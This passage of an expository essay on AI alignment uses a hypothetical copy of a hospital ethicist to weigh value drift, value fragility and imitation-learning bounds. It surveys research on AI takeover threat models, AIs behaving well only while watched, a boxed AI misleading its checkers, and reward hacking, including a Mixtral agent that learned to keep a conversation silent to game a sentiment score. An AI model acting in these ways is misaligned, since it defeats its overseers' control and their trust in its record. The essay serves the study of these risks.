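People would probably disagree about whether a person survives as an exact copy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey did not ask about an original and a copy who live side by side, which is a harder case for someone who wants to survive.

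Shulman also points out that a selfish person would have a reason to want *unfaithful* copies. Suppose A creates copies B and C and cares about both equally. A's wishes are best fulfilled if B and C also care equally about each other, but an exact copy of A would care only about itself and its own future copies, so A would want to change B and C.

None of this matters much for the man with the lung disease, because the right ruling does not depend on which Ana "I" refers to. It would matter a great deal if the copy controlled Ana's savings or had a say in whether the hospital switched the copy off.

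### Drift that the person would endorse

A copy is exact only at the moment of copying. An emulation that runs a hundred times faster than a brain has a century of experience in a year. One commenter told Wyeth that their own values had changed over the past ten years and that a fast copy would therefore diverge from them quickly, partly because it would find ordinary conversation boring.

Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways their values change. The commenter attributed about 70% of this endorsement to tautology, because people approve of whatever they value now, 20% to self-justification in hindsight, and only 10% to real agreement between the earlier and later selves. The commenter added that a future self might be horrifying after a few hundred years of drift. Wyeth thought values become much more stable in adulthood. The commenter agreed that they become more stable but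 said they still change over decades, and that people are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

The later self's approval proves very little, since a copy that had become callous would approve of being callous. A better test is whether the *earlier* self would agree to the change after learning what led to it. Suppose that after hundreds of cases Ana's copy decides that families know more about patients' wishes than Ana had assumed. She reads the files and agrees. The copy now rules differently than she used to, but it acts on her values better than before. Suppose instead that fifty years of files leave the copy numb, and it starts to favour whichever ruling closes a case soonest. The copy might call this realism, but Ana would be appalled even after reading the files.

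Engineers could run this test on an emulation by saving Ana's state on the first day, restarting it from time to time, and showing it the later copy's rulings and reasons. The saved Ana might fall for a clever but bad argument, or reject a good one because she lacked the experience behind it. Still, an ordinary person can't be tested this way at all, because their earlier self is no longer available to ask.

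Drift can also be prevented, though this means deleting copies before their values can change. Shulman describes saving an emulation when it is rested and at its most productive, making a fresh copy for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. Beforehand, engineers could give the saved version psychological tests, observe it in staged situations, and inspect its software. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations whose members accept deletion for a shared purpose.

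Frequent resets would spare patients the harsh rulings Ana writes at the end of an eleven-hour day. But she would never learn from a ruling that turned out badly. Engineers could save a new version whenever a copy learned something useful, though each new version would add a little drift. The scheme also requires that Ana accept dying thousands of times a day, which many decent people would not.

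Owners may also have reasons to change their emulations. Shulman expects competition to push an emulation's wages down to the cost of running it. If an alteration raised productivity but risked insanity or changed values, owners who refused it could go out of business. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) also expects uploading to lead to enhanced minds, not only faithful ones. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon calls emulation "not a stable resting point", though she thinks it may help people build safe AI.

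A commenter raised a similar worry with Wyeth, asking who would win if one company used only faithful uploads while its rival built minds that could hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven. Wyeth suggested that regulators could ban reckless modifications, or that emulations could learn to improve themselves while losing almost no competitiveness, and that the emulations could work the problem out in any case. This is a hope rather than a worked-out plan, and even a perfect scan doesn't remove the pressure to alter the copy afterwards.

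### A copy with more power than its original

Ana may also lack settled values about some of the situations her copy would face. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, told Wyeth that he feared what people might do with the resources of entire stars or galaxies.

Dai sees no reason to expect human values to cope with distribution shift any better than machine learning systems do. He worries that if people gained great power very quickly, their moral development might not keep up, and their judgments could become close to random. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what someone most wanted might instead find an irresistible new addiction or a persuasive but mistaken moral argument.

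He gives the example of a person who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The person has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, whether saving it first helps if nobody intends to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Ana's moral instincts come from a life without such creatures, so an exact copy of her would have as much trouble answering these questions as she would.

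Dai also thinks that manipulating people's values is easier than defending them, because the manipulator can easily measure success. Saved copies would make manipulation even easier. Anyone who obtained one copy of Ana could try a million arguments on it, resetting it after each, and then use the most effective one on every copy in service.

Wyeth's answer is to emulate many people, more than ten at first and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turned out to be evil, the others could "band together and enforce norms", as people do now. This is plausible when the copies come from different people. But several thousand copies of Ana would hardly restrain one another where Ana is wrong, because each would think the others had acted well.

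Shulman notes that a government could staff its entire police force and army with copies of one saved person, perhaps with one copy for every resident. It could use them to uphold a liberal democracy or to impose a permanent tyranny. His proposal for mutual restraint relies instead on copies of different people. Two distrustful states would inspect each other using joint teams of copies from both ruling groups. Any inspector could raise a public alarm, and regular resets would keep the inspectors from taking secrets back to their own states.

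Another commenter was less hopeful and expected owners to abuse emulations on private servers, where the emulations could not rise up as mistreated citizens can. Wyeth replied that nobody can predict an emulation society in that much detail, and that the aim should be to shape its early rules. He also suggested choosing the first people to emulate for their philosophical competence, but Dai objected that many would see such a group as unrepresentative of humanity. Mutual restraint and careful selection may both be sensible, but neither makes a copy more trustworthy than the person it came from.

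### Whether an aligned AI has to be a copy

Wyeth is more confident that emulation is necessary for alignment than that it is sufficient. *Weak upload necessity* is the claim that it is very difficult in practice to build an agent smarter than a typical person and aligned with her unless the agent is built, openly or not, around an emulation of her. *Strong upload necessity* is the claim that no successor can be perfectly aligned unless it is an emulation.

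He thinks there is a decent chance that the strong version holds for nearly everyone, but he is sure that strong sufficiency does not. If he is right about both, some people cannot have a perfectly aligned successor.

Wyeth's example of weak necessity is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to achieve a person's goals while learning from her behaviour what they are. The AI does not need to model how she bends her wrist when she flosses. But Wyeth thinks that to predict her preferences across a huge range of tasks, it may need a model of her detailed enough to amount to an emulation. He claims that if such a system succeeded, this would probably be why, but not that every such system would succeed.

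Wyeth suspects that a person's values are about as complex as their whole mind, so that evaluating them exactly means more or less running the mind. Dai replied that this depends on a disputed philosophical assumption. Dai argued that if there are facts about how to turn someone's vague wishes into definite preferences, an AI could use those facts without emulating anyone, and an emulation of a person with no talent for philosophy might never discover them. Wyeth answered that his plan requires only some of the emulations to discover these facts.

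Ordinary life seems full of counterexamples, and Wyeth discusses three:

- Altruists care about strangers, but usually much less than the strangers care about themselves. Completely selfless altruists might be roughly aligned with one another without being copies, and Wyeth accepts this as a possible exception. Even so, he suspects that each would build a slightly different ideal world.
- Parents, in his view, are not truly aligned with their children. They partly create the agreement by teaching the children their own values, and they also have very detailed mental models of them.
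- Close friends are somewhat aligned, but he thinks the closeness of a friendship essentially *is* the detail with which each friend simulates the other.

These replies work only against perfect alignment, or if "emulation" is used very loosely. A friend with a rough mental model of the man with the lung disease would probably know that he wanted three weeks on a ventilator, though no friend's model comes close to an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Parents also keep small children alive without sharing their values or emulating their brains.

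Wyeth accepts another exception, in which a superintelligent AI locked in a box could write mathematical proofs for a separate program to check. In principle, its users would need neither an emulation nor an AI that cared about them. He doubts this would stay safe in practice, since the AI might attack the checker or mislead people by choosing which proofs to supply. But the example shows that a narrow task with checkable results requires much less agreement about values than running the world would.

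### Why small errors about values might be disastrous

The case for very close matching depends heavily on the premise that human values are fragile, meaning that a powerful agent with slightly wrong values would produce an almost worthless future. Yudkowsky argued for this in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagined a mind that had nearly all human values but had lost one:

- Without boredom, it might replay a single ideal experience until the end of time.
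- If it valued good feelings but not what they are about, it might feel that it had made discoveries or helped friends without doing either.
- If it did not value conscious experience, it might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky wrote that "a single blow" could shatter all value, though not every blow would. He did not expect a powerful mind to notice a missing value and restore it. An agent with a fixed goal explores only as much as is useful, then repeats the best option it has found. He thinks human boredom, which makes us seek novelty for its own sake, is a product of our particular evolution.

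He did not require a perfect match. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he wrote that people might even want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just sympathy, boredom and consciousness.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, sketches a more general argument in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*. Let U be the true value of an outcome and V a slightly wrong measure of it. Among familiar outcomes, U and V rise together. A powerful optimizer searches a far larger space, where the correlation may break down. If it breaks down completely, then

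E[U | V is at its maximum] ≈ E[U],

so the outcome with the best V is worth about as much, on average, as one picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing. The reward models in the previous section failed on unusual answers in much the same way.

Suppose Ana's copy aims to fulfill every patient's *recorded* wishes. In an ordinary hospital, this goal is close to what Ana wants. But with unlimited power, the copy could best achieve it by persuading everyone to record wishes that are trivial to satisfy.

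Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because it still needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks. He also observes that, taken strictly, the argument applies to differences in values between people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repeated bliss or a perfect life inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky's examples treat as disasters. People might come to agree if they reflected long enough, but that is an empirical guess. The argument even applies within one life, because a book or a love affair can change someone's values slightly. By this reasoning, a copy of Ana whose values had drifted for a month would be as dangerous as a stranger.

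Carlsmith takes the example to show that much of the danger comes from letting *any* single agent run the universe, not that only his present self could run it safely. People with different values live together partly because none of them has unchecked power. He warns that this is limited comfort if AIs hold all the power and none of them cares about humans, since a balance of power among the AIs would not protect anyone else.

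### An AI that follows instructions

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who works with him at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a newer version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay from November 2025, reconstructs it in four steps:

1. Anything like current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
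2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over the world and get what it wants most.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with these methods, the result will be an almost worthless world.

Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at the AI developer Anthropic, is unsure about the strange drives. Early in training, language models learn from human text what honesty and helpfulness mean, so these concepts can shape their motives. Evolution could not give humans the goal of "genetic fitness" in this way, because nobody had the concept. He also thinks pessimists count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence but ignore good behaviour. Even so, he finds it plausible that AIs built this way will have quite alien motives. He calls motives "human-like" if they use human concepts, even if no human has them,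 so an AI that wanted only paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would count.

Carlsmith largely accepts that the AI's favourite world would be worthless, provided the AI has long-term goals and optimizes extremely hard for them. But he objects to judging an AI's safety by whether its favourite world would be good. Yudkowsky calls an AI that is safe to leave in permanent charge a "sovereign". Carlsmith agrees that current methods cannot produce one, but he does not think anyone should try. Even an AI with perfect values would have reason to take over, since people might otherwise get in the way of the best outcome. He wants AIs that follow instructions and do not take over at all.

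Carlsmith therefore questions whether the AI would attempt a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that among many strange drives at least one will be insatiable, so the AI will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that an AI can have some reason to seize power and still decide against it. The decision also depends on how content the AI is with its best harmless option, how averse it is to the methods it would need, and how much it fears failing. A little ambition is enough if takeover takes almost no effort or risk, but it may not be if people have closed off the easy routes, especially for AIs of intermediate ability.

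The motives he relies on concern actions, not outcomes. The honest person he has in mind asks "Would this be a lie?" and refuses if it would, even if refusing now will lead her to tell five lies later. An AI could treat "Does this follow my instructions?" in the same way. If somebody told it to earn money over ten years, it would plan ahead because the instruction required planning, but it would have no long-term aim of its own that would give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

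Carlsmith thinks motives of this kind tolerate small errors better. Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", a concept that differs slightly from honesty but matched it throughout training. The AI may still refuse to lie in the new cases that matter, just as two honest people can disagree about odd hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy in practice. He compares this to an image-recognition program that reliably identifies unfamiliar photographs of cats even though its concept of a cat differs from ours. The difference would matter far more if the program had to find the most cat-like image possible.

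Strange motives will produce strange behaviour on *some* inputs, but his main complaint is that the argument doesn't show they will produce a catastrophic grab for power on the inputs an AI will actually meet. He knows of no developed argument that instruction-following is fragile in the way that long-term values may be.

### Where this tolerance runs out

Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make an AI harder to predict. If researchers knew that an AI understood honesty exactly as people do, they could be more confident about its behaviour in untested situations. With schmonesty, they can rely only on the record of its past agreement with honesty. Strange motives could also lead an AI to behave well deliberately while people are watching, which would make that record unreliable evidence.

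He takes the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem just as seriously. Some AIs will need to pursue long-term results, because people will ask them to. An AI that refuses to lie may then find a harmful plan that involves no lying, and adding more prohibitions may lead it to a plan that nobody thought to prohibit. Even an exact copy of a conscientious person might find a harmful plan that her conscience doesn't rule out, given enough power and a strong enough aim.

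Making the scruples stronger helps only up to a point. If they are too weak, a large enough prize will outweigh them. But an AI with an absolute ban on lying might become so obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says is false that it becomes useless. Carlsmith thinks the scruples need a finite weight that somebody has to get roughly right.

One commenter on the essay argued that an AI that simply wanted reward would behave well only while people could control it, so people could learn little from its good record. Another doubted that current training would make scruples central to an AI, suggesting that people often follow norms because they want to think well of themselves, whereas training mostly rewards AIs for results. Carlsmith finds superintelligent AIs with alien motives extremely frightening, even if they follow instructions. He hopes that less capable AIs of this kind can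 help researchers find a better option before anyone has to rely on superintelligent ones.

His argument is about safety, though, not about preserving anyone's values. An obedient AI could follow the lung patient's directive and let him die. How close the imitation has to be depends on the job. If Ana's system only sorts files and sends unfamiliar ones to a committee, it can misunderstand her in many ways, as long as it recognises the unfamiliar ones. If it writes rulings that doctors can appeal, its idea of what patients want has to agree with hers in cases like this man's. If it set permanent rules for every hospital and nobody could overrule it, a small difference from Ana could do enormous harm, and even an exact copy might not be good enough.

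## How to measure the gap between an imitation and the person

To say how closely an imitation of Ana must match her for a given job, engineers need a numerical measure of how the two differ. Several such measures are in common use, and their results differ most for rare, grave acts.

### Four measures

Suppose Ana never falsifies a patient's record. Her imitation decides exactly as she does, except that it has a one-in-a-million chance of falsifying the record at each decision.

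The average error rate is the share of decisions that the imitation makes differently than she would, here one in a million. Every difference counts equally, so falsifying a record raises the rate no more than sending a file to the wrong committee.

The total variation distance is the largest gap between Ana and the imitation in the probability of any one event. Here the largest gap is in the probability of falsifying the record, so the distance is also one in a million.

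The KL divergence compares probabilities by their ratio. If P and Q give probabilities to the possible actions a, then

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)).

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average evidence per decision that an observer gains for P over Q if P is making the decisions. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

KL(Ana||imitation) is about a millionth of a nat. Ana gives falsification probability zero, so it drops out of the sum, leaving only the decision she does make, which has probability 1 for her and 0.999999 for the imitation. KL(imitation||Ana) is infinite because the imitation gives falsification a positive probability, which is divided by Ana's zero.

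Infinity seems a fitting score for an imitation that falsifies records, but KL(imitation||Ana) hardly registers an omission. Yudkowsky's example was a person who raises a vital objection about once in a hundred rounds, and an imitation that never objects. The two failures score very differently:

| Measure, per decision | Imitation sometimes falsifies, person never does | Imitation never objects, person sometimes does |
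|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Total variation distance | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| KL(person\|\|imitation) | 0.000001 nats | infinite |
| KL(imitation\|\|person) | infinite | 0.01 nats |

Training by prediction reduces KL(person||imitation), because the training data consist of what the person did. This training penalizes an imitation heavily for ruling out something the person does, but only slightly for occasionally doing something the person would not.

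Engineers can minimise the divergence in the other direction when they train a small "student" model to copy a larger "teacher". *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) explains that a student too small to copy everything can then concentrate on the behaviour it can manage, while being discouraged from responses the teacher would be unlikely to give. But the calculation requires the teacher's probability for whatever the student did, which a teacher model can supply but Ana can't. The paper also assumes that the divergence is finite for every candidate student, which excludes the falsifying imitation.

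They also found that judging candidates on the wrong histories can be misleading. Suppose a bad policy often gets into a situation that a good policy handles badly but almost never enters. The good policy will look worse if both are scored on the bad policy's histories. Several common training methods can therefore get stuck on the bad policy.

### Rare acts over a million decisions

Three thousand copies that each make one decision a day will together make a million decisions in under a year. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a falsified record, the chance of at least one falsified record by then is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%, even if no falsification affects any later case.

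KL(Ana||imitation) adds up to one nat over those decisions. More generally, if Ana never does something and this divergence totals K over the whole run, the chance that the imitation ever does it is at most 1 − e^(−K). To keep that chance at 1% over a million decisions, engineers need a divergence of about a hundred-millionth of a nat per decision. Testing for this is hopeless in practice, as with Yudkowsky's rare saboteurs, because 95% confidence would take about 300 million decisions without a falsification.

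A total variation distance of 1% over the whole run means that no event becomes more than one percentage point more likely. An event could therefore go from 1% to 2%, or from one in a billion to about 1%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, argue that the second change should worry us far more. They write that in a world that people largely run, people keep truly devastating events below even a 1% chance, and that there may be an arbitrarily good reason why a person never does something.

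KL(imitation||Ana) does better here, but it still limits rare events only loosely. Any event that is impossible under Ana is also impossible under the imitation if this divergence is finite. But if it totals 0.1 nats over the run, an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance under Ana can have a chance of up to 3.7% under the imitation. A one-in-a-billion event can have a chance of up to 0.7%, which is millions of times higher.

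### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that controls this direction of the divergence without asking the demonstrator for any probabilities. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the learner could restart after a mistake, as if a driver got a new car after each crash. Theirs never restarts. It works as follows:

1. The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a weight. The list may be infinite. It could contain every program that computes a policy within a time limit, for example, with longer programs getting less weight.
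2. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to one.
3. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
4. For every possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
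5. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

In the case of the man with the lung disease, suppose two models of Ana are still plausible after her two years of rulings. In one, she follows documents, and the chance that she upholds the directive is 98%. In the other, she follows patients' wishes, and the chance is 5%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two models' probabilities, which is 5% for upholding and 2% for overriding. It therefore decides by itself 7% of the time and asks Ana the other 93%. On an ordinary file the two models agree, so it hardly ever asks. If any model it keeps gives zero probability to Ana falsifying a record, the imitator will never falsify one on its own.

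Ana has to be reachable, but in the hospital's plan she has left. When somebody calls her about a strange file, she also has to answer as well as she would have if she had been following the case.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true model of the demonstrator starts with weight w, the imitator's chance of ever dropping it is at most α/w. They also prove that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking, summed over an unlimited future, have a finite expected total. The imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often. As long as the true model is among those the imitator keeps, KL(imitator||demonstrator) over t decisions grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per decision shrinks towards zero.

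The result about rare events follows. Let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout, and let N be the number of possible actions. Let

S = t² N (24/w + 12)/α³.

Then the probability that the event happens under the imitator, with the true model kept throughout, is at most

S / [log(S/27p) − 3 log log(1 + S^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³.

This goes to zero as p does, so events that are unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts. This result holds only if the world responds to an action the same way regardless of who chose it.

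In a toy test, the imitator took over from a travel agency employee who specifies restaurants for three clients. Each request involves four features, such as a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature a third of the time, two thirds of the time, or always. That makes 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the employee. A client quits once the recommendations so far fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client ever quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run. Most steps involve no request, so it asked for help with roughly one request in 25.

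At step 1,000 in these runs, for example, the kept models assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one combination of features for the second client. The correct probability was 0.22, but the imitator cautiously used the lowest value, 0.11.

The imitator performed far better than the theorem guarantees. With α at 10^−14, as in the test, and equal starting weights for all the models, S is at least 2 × 10^50. The bound on a bad event then falls below 100% only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing it has more than ten quadrillion zeros after the decimal point. So the theorem establishes that the imitator's probability of causing a bad event approaches zero as the demonstrator's does, but it gives a hospital no usable figure. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

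### Whether a person can be among the hypotheses

All these theorems assume realizability, meaning that the true demonstrator is on the imitator's list. This held by construction in the travel agency. Cohen and colleagues concede that it is often infeasible for real people, and that some mismatch between a person and any computational model of them will always remain. They think a list would plausibly be good enough if its best approximation rarely causes a bad event, but they have not proved this.

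Suppose no model on the list is right about everything. One correctly predicts that Ana never falsifies records but is wrong about how she handles religious objections to treatment. After a month full of such objections, its weight may fall so low that the imitator drops it. The remaining models may predict how she handles religious objections very well but all be slightly wrong about falsification. If the true model had been on the list, the imitator would have kept it, because it is right about religious objections too.

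Any model that gives Ana's exact probabilities of action in every situation satisfies realizability. The condition concerns her behaviour, so it does not strictly require a copy of her brain. But because there are so many possible situations, the only model certain to match her in all of them may be one that works as she does.

A list of all computer programs includes an emulation of the person's brain, if a computer can run one. Practical systems search far smaller spaces, and neural networks so far have probably been too small to contain such an emulation. Larger networks may reach a stage called "pseudorealizability", in which the emulation is among the hypotheses but takes so many bits to describe that it starts with a tiny share of the prior probability.

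In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Michael Cohen's forum post about the conservative imitator, Christiano raised the concern that a tiny starting weight could mean an enormous number of questions. Cohen conceded that in the worst case N wrong models could err one after another and take N questions to remove, but he found this preposterous as a picture of real learning. He argued that an ordinary observation, such as a paragraph of text, would refute at least half of the heavier models at once, so the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of N.

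Christiano was more worried about the models left after that phase, which predict the person well and go wrong only at some chosen moment. If the models are a trillion bits long, he wrote, it would not be surprising if the true one were 100 bits longer than a harmful rival. The rival would then start with 2^100 times the true model's weight, and if the number of questions rises in proportion, there would be too many to ask.

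Cohen expected the true model to be shorter than its rivals, because a rival must compute both what the person would do and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program is not always simpler to specify than the whole. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, sketched a method in which the number of questions depends on the ratio of the harmful models' total weight to a minimum weight for the true model. Christiano accepted the sketch for people whose choices involve no chance. But he thought there was a significant probability that the ratio was 2^100 or more, so the disagreement about whether the number of questions would be practical remained.

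### A reward-seeking agent held close to an imitation

When developers train a predictive model further on rewards, they usually add a KL penalty that keeps the new policy close to the original model. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the original model only approximates the person whose conduct people trust.

Predictive training makes KL(person||imitation) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent||imitation) small, but KL(agent||person) can still be infinite. Ana would never falsify a record, but her imitation gives each falsification a one-in-a-million chance. If a reward-seeking agent raises that chance to certainty for one chosen record, it adds log(1,000,000), or about 14 nats, to KL(agent||imitation). The same change makes KL(agent||person) infinite, so no finite limit on that divergence would allow it.

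Limiting the total variation distance would be worse still. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions that maximize reward become likelier, even if the agent stays close to a perfect imitation. When those actions are harmful, the agent uses all of the permitted deviation to make them likelier.

Their main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitation, which averages the predictions of every hypothesis about the person in proportion to its weight. Once something happens that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward from then on, and its total KL divergence from the imitation is no more than roughly the length of a short program. The program must define the reward, recognise the new event, and compute one number from the reward target and the imitation's record of predictions. The bound does not depend on how decent the person is, how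 much data the imitation learned from, or how long the agent runs.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about the person with a slightly longer one. For example, the first might be "Ana decides by patients' wishes", and the second "Ana decides by patients' wishes until the first case with the new lung drug, and after that does whatever earns the most reward". Both fit every ruling so far equally well. If the second takes Δ more bits to write down, it has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, so the imitation cannot rule it out. When the new case arrives, the agent starts to act as the second hypothesis predicts. Its total divergence from the imitation is about Δ bits, mostly at the start, because each such action increases the weight the imitation gives that hypothesis.

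More data helps very little. Simple events stop being unprecedented once they occur, so the simplest remaining unprecedented event takes a longer program to describe over time. But the length of that program grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

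The theorem is about an idealized reasoner that nobody can build, and it is alarming only if we also assume that policies with nearly maximal reward are dangerous. It shows only that such a policy exists within the budget. Whether a real training process would find one has to be tested empirically.

### The silent teacher

To see whether real systems behave this way, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of the language model Mixtral. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

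Standard practice is to penalize KL divergence at each token, but the researchers could not get this to work. A light penalty no longer mattered once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a heavy one kept it from learning at all. They instead built the agent so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a set limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies, which count as neutral and score 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many of them fit into 256 tokens, and the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used almost none of it, because Mixtral already predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. With 10 nats, the agent could not force this pattern but still used nearly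 all of its budget trying, with moderate success.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85% of them and to the 20-nat agent in 89%. It also judged the original more complex and less predictable, in 71% and 96% of the pairs.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent guarantee an outcome that had about a one in 22,000 chance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral. They inferred this because nobody knows the true probabilities needed to measure it.

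The drift was no milder in longer conversations. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats of total divergence and rose with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Engineers who watch only the average per token could therefore miss a permanent change in behaviour if the divergence that produces it occurs at the start.

The experiment supports the middle of the argument, that an optimizer can find a simple pattern its imitation failed to rule out, and can then keep following it with little added penalty. It did not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple *because* they are optimal, since silence is simple anyway and happened to earn high reward. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian reasoner and was not imitating any particular person, and the teacher in the experiment became rude, which is far from dangerous.

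### Attempts at a practical version

Cohen and colleagues propose holding the agent close to the conservative imitator instead. As long as that imitator keeps the true model on its list of plausible ones, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. KL(agent||imitator) is therefore at least as large as KL(agent||person), so an agent that stays within budget against the imitator also does so against the person. They summarize the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent must sometimes decline to act and ask for help, and it gives up some of what superhuman ability could achieve. They also did not know a practical way to compute the imitator. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the list of plausible models, but they were reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers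 every relevant possibility.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes the closest thing to a runnable version of the conservative imitator. Its algorithm uses k models, at least s of which are safe. It draws an answer from one model chosen at random, then computes the probability each model assigns to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. When s and R are both 1, this is exactly the conservative imitator's rule of taking the lowest probability, applied to a fixed group of models.

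Kalai and colleagues prove that their combination of several models has a risk of any kind of bad output that is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Suppose the hospital has three imitations of Ana, and someone has tampered with one so that it often falsifies records. The other two do so once in a million decisions. With s = 2 and R = 10, the combined system falsifies records in at most one decision in 100,000, and nobody needs to know which imitation is the bad one. But no combination can remove an error that all three share, so the guarantee limits the system's risk relative to the safest imitations, not relative to Ana.

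The models also have to overlap, because even harmless language models may spread their probabilities over very different wordings, and then the system mostly abstains. If an imitator took the lowest probability token by token and its models overlapped by 99% at each one, it would have less than a 1% chance of finishing a 500-token ruling without stopping to ask. Comparing verdicts would work better than comparing texts. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can also sharply reduce the protection, and it proposes a revised algorithm that tries to identify and exclude such models.

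In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply the same caution to learning from ratings. They train several policies on separate parts of the preference data, then combine them using a worst-case rule that favours actions on which the policies agree. Their proof covers small problems in which the learner can list every situation in a table.

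*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) partly relaxes realizability. In Ana's terms, the imitator learns from her rulings at one hospital and sees how cases unfolded under her at a second, but not what she decided there. It picks one policy that fits the rulings and a set of "validators", which are rival policies that also fit them. It acts until a validator disagrees, then stops. It uses the cases from the second hospital to choose validators that will disagree in time. With about 100 validators, the imitator continues past the point where any given rival would have disagreed in at most about 1% of all the second hospital's cases, on average. It could therefore miss every disagreement from a rival that disagrees in fewer than 1% of cases.

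The guarantee weakens only gradually if no available policy matches Ana exactly. But it limits only the average loss, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error that the engineers will accept. That number is practical for an error of 1%, but an error of one in a million would require something like a trillion demonstrations.

Another approach also chooses from a known set of policies, but it decides when to ask by comparing situations rather than weighing models of the person against one another. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that asks a mentor whenever a situation is too unlike those it has already seen. They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor and its rate of questions both approach zero over time, even when some mistakes are irreversible.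 The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features in a situation grows. With ten features, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T^(21/22), barely slower than T itself.

Their agent also needs a measure of how similar two situations are. On paper, the man with the lung disease resembles dozens of Ana's earlier patients because he has a valid directive, his family objects and he cannot speak. Unless the measure gives great weight to one new drug, the agent will treat his case as familiar and will not ask.

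## Why imitations that match in training fail in new situations

Most imitators cannot ask for help. Engineers usually build them by behaviour cloning, which means using ordinary supervised learning to train a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. They then test the model on situations they held back from training. A model can do very well on that test and still fail badly in use, for several reasons that researchers, mostly in robotics, have worked out. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), still lists among the field's basic difficulties that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes.

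### Errors that lead to more errors

An imitator that steers a car badly changes what it sees next, whereas a program that mislabels a photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes how steering errors build up. The car drifts from the centre of the road, and the camera shows views that were rare in training because the human driver stayed in the middle. The imitator is more likely to err on these unfamiliar views, so the car drifts further and often leaves the road.

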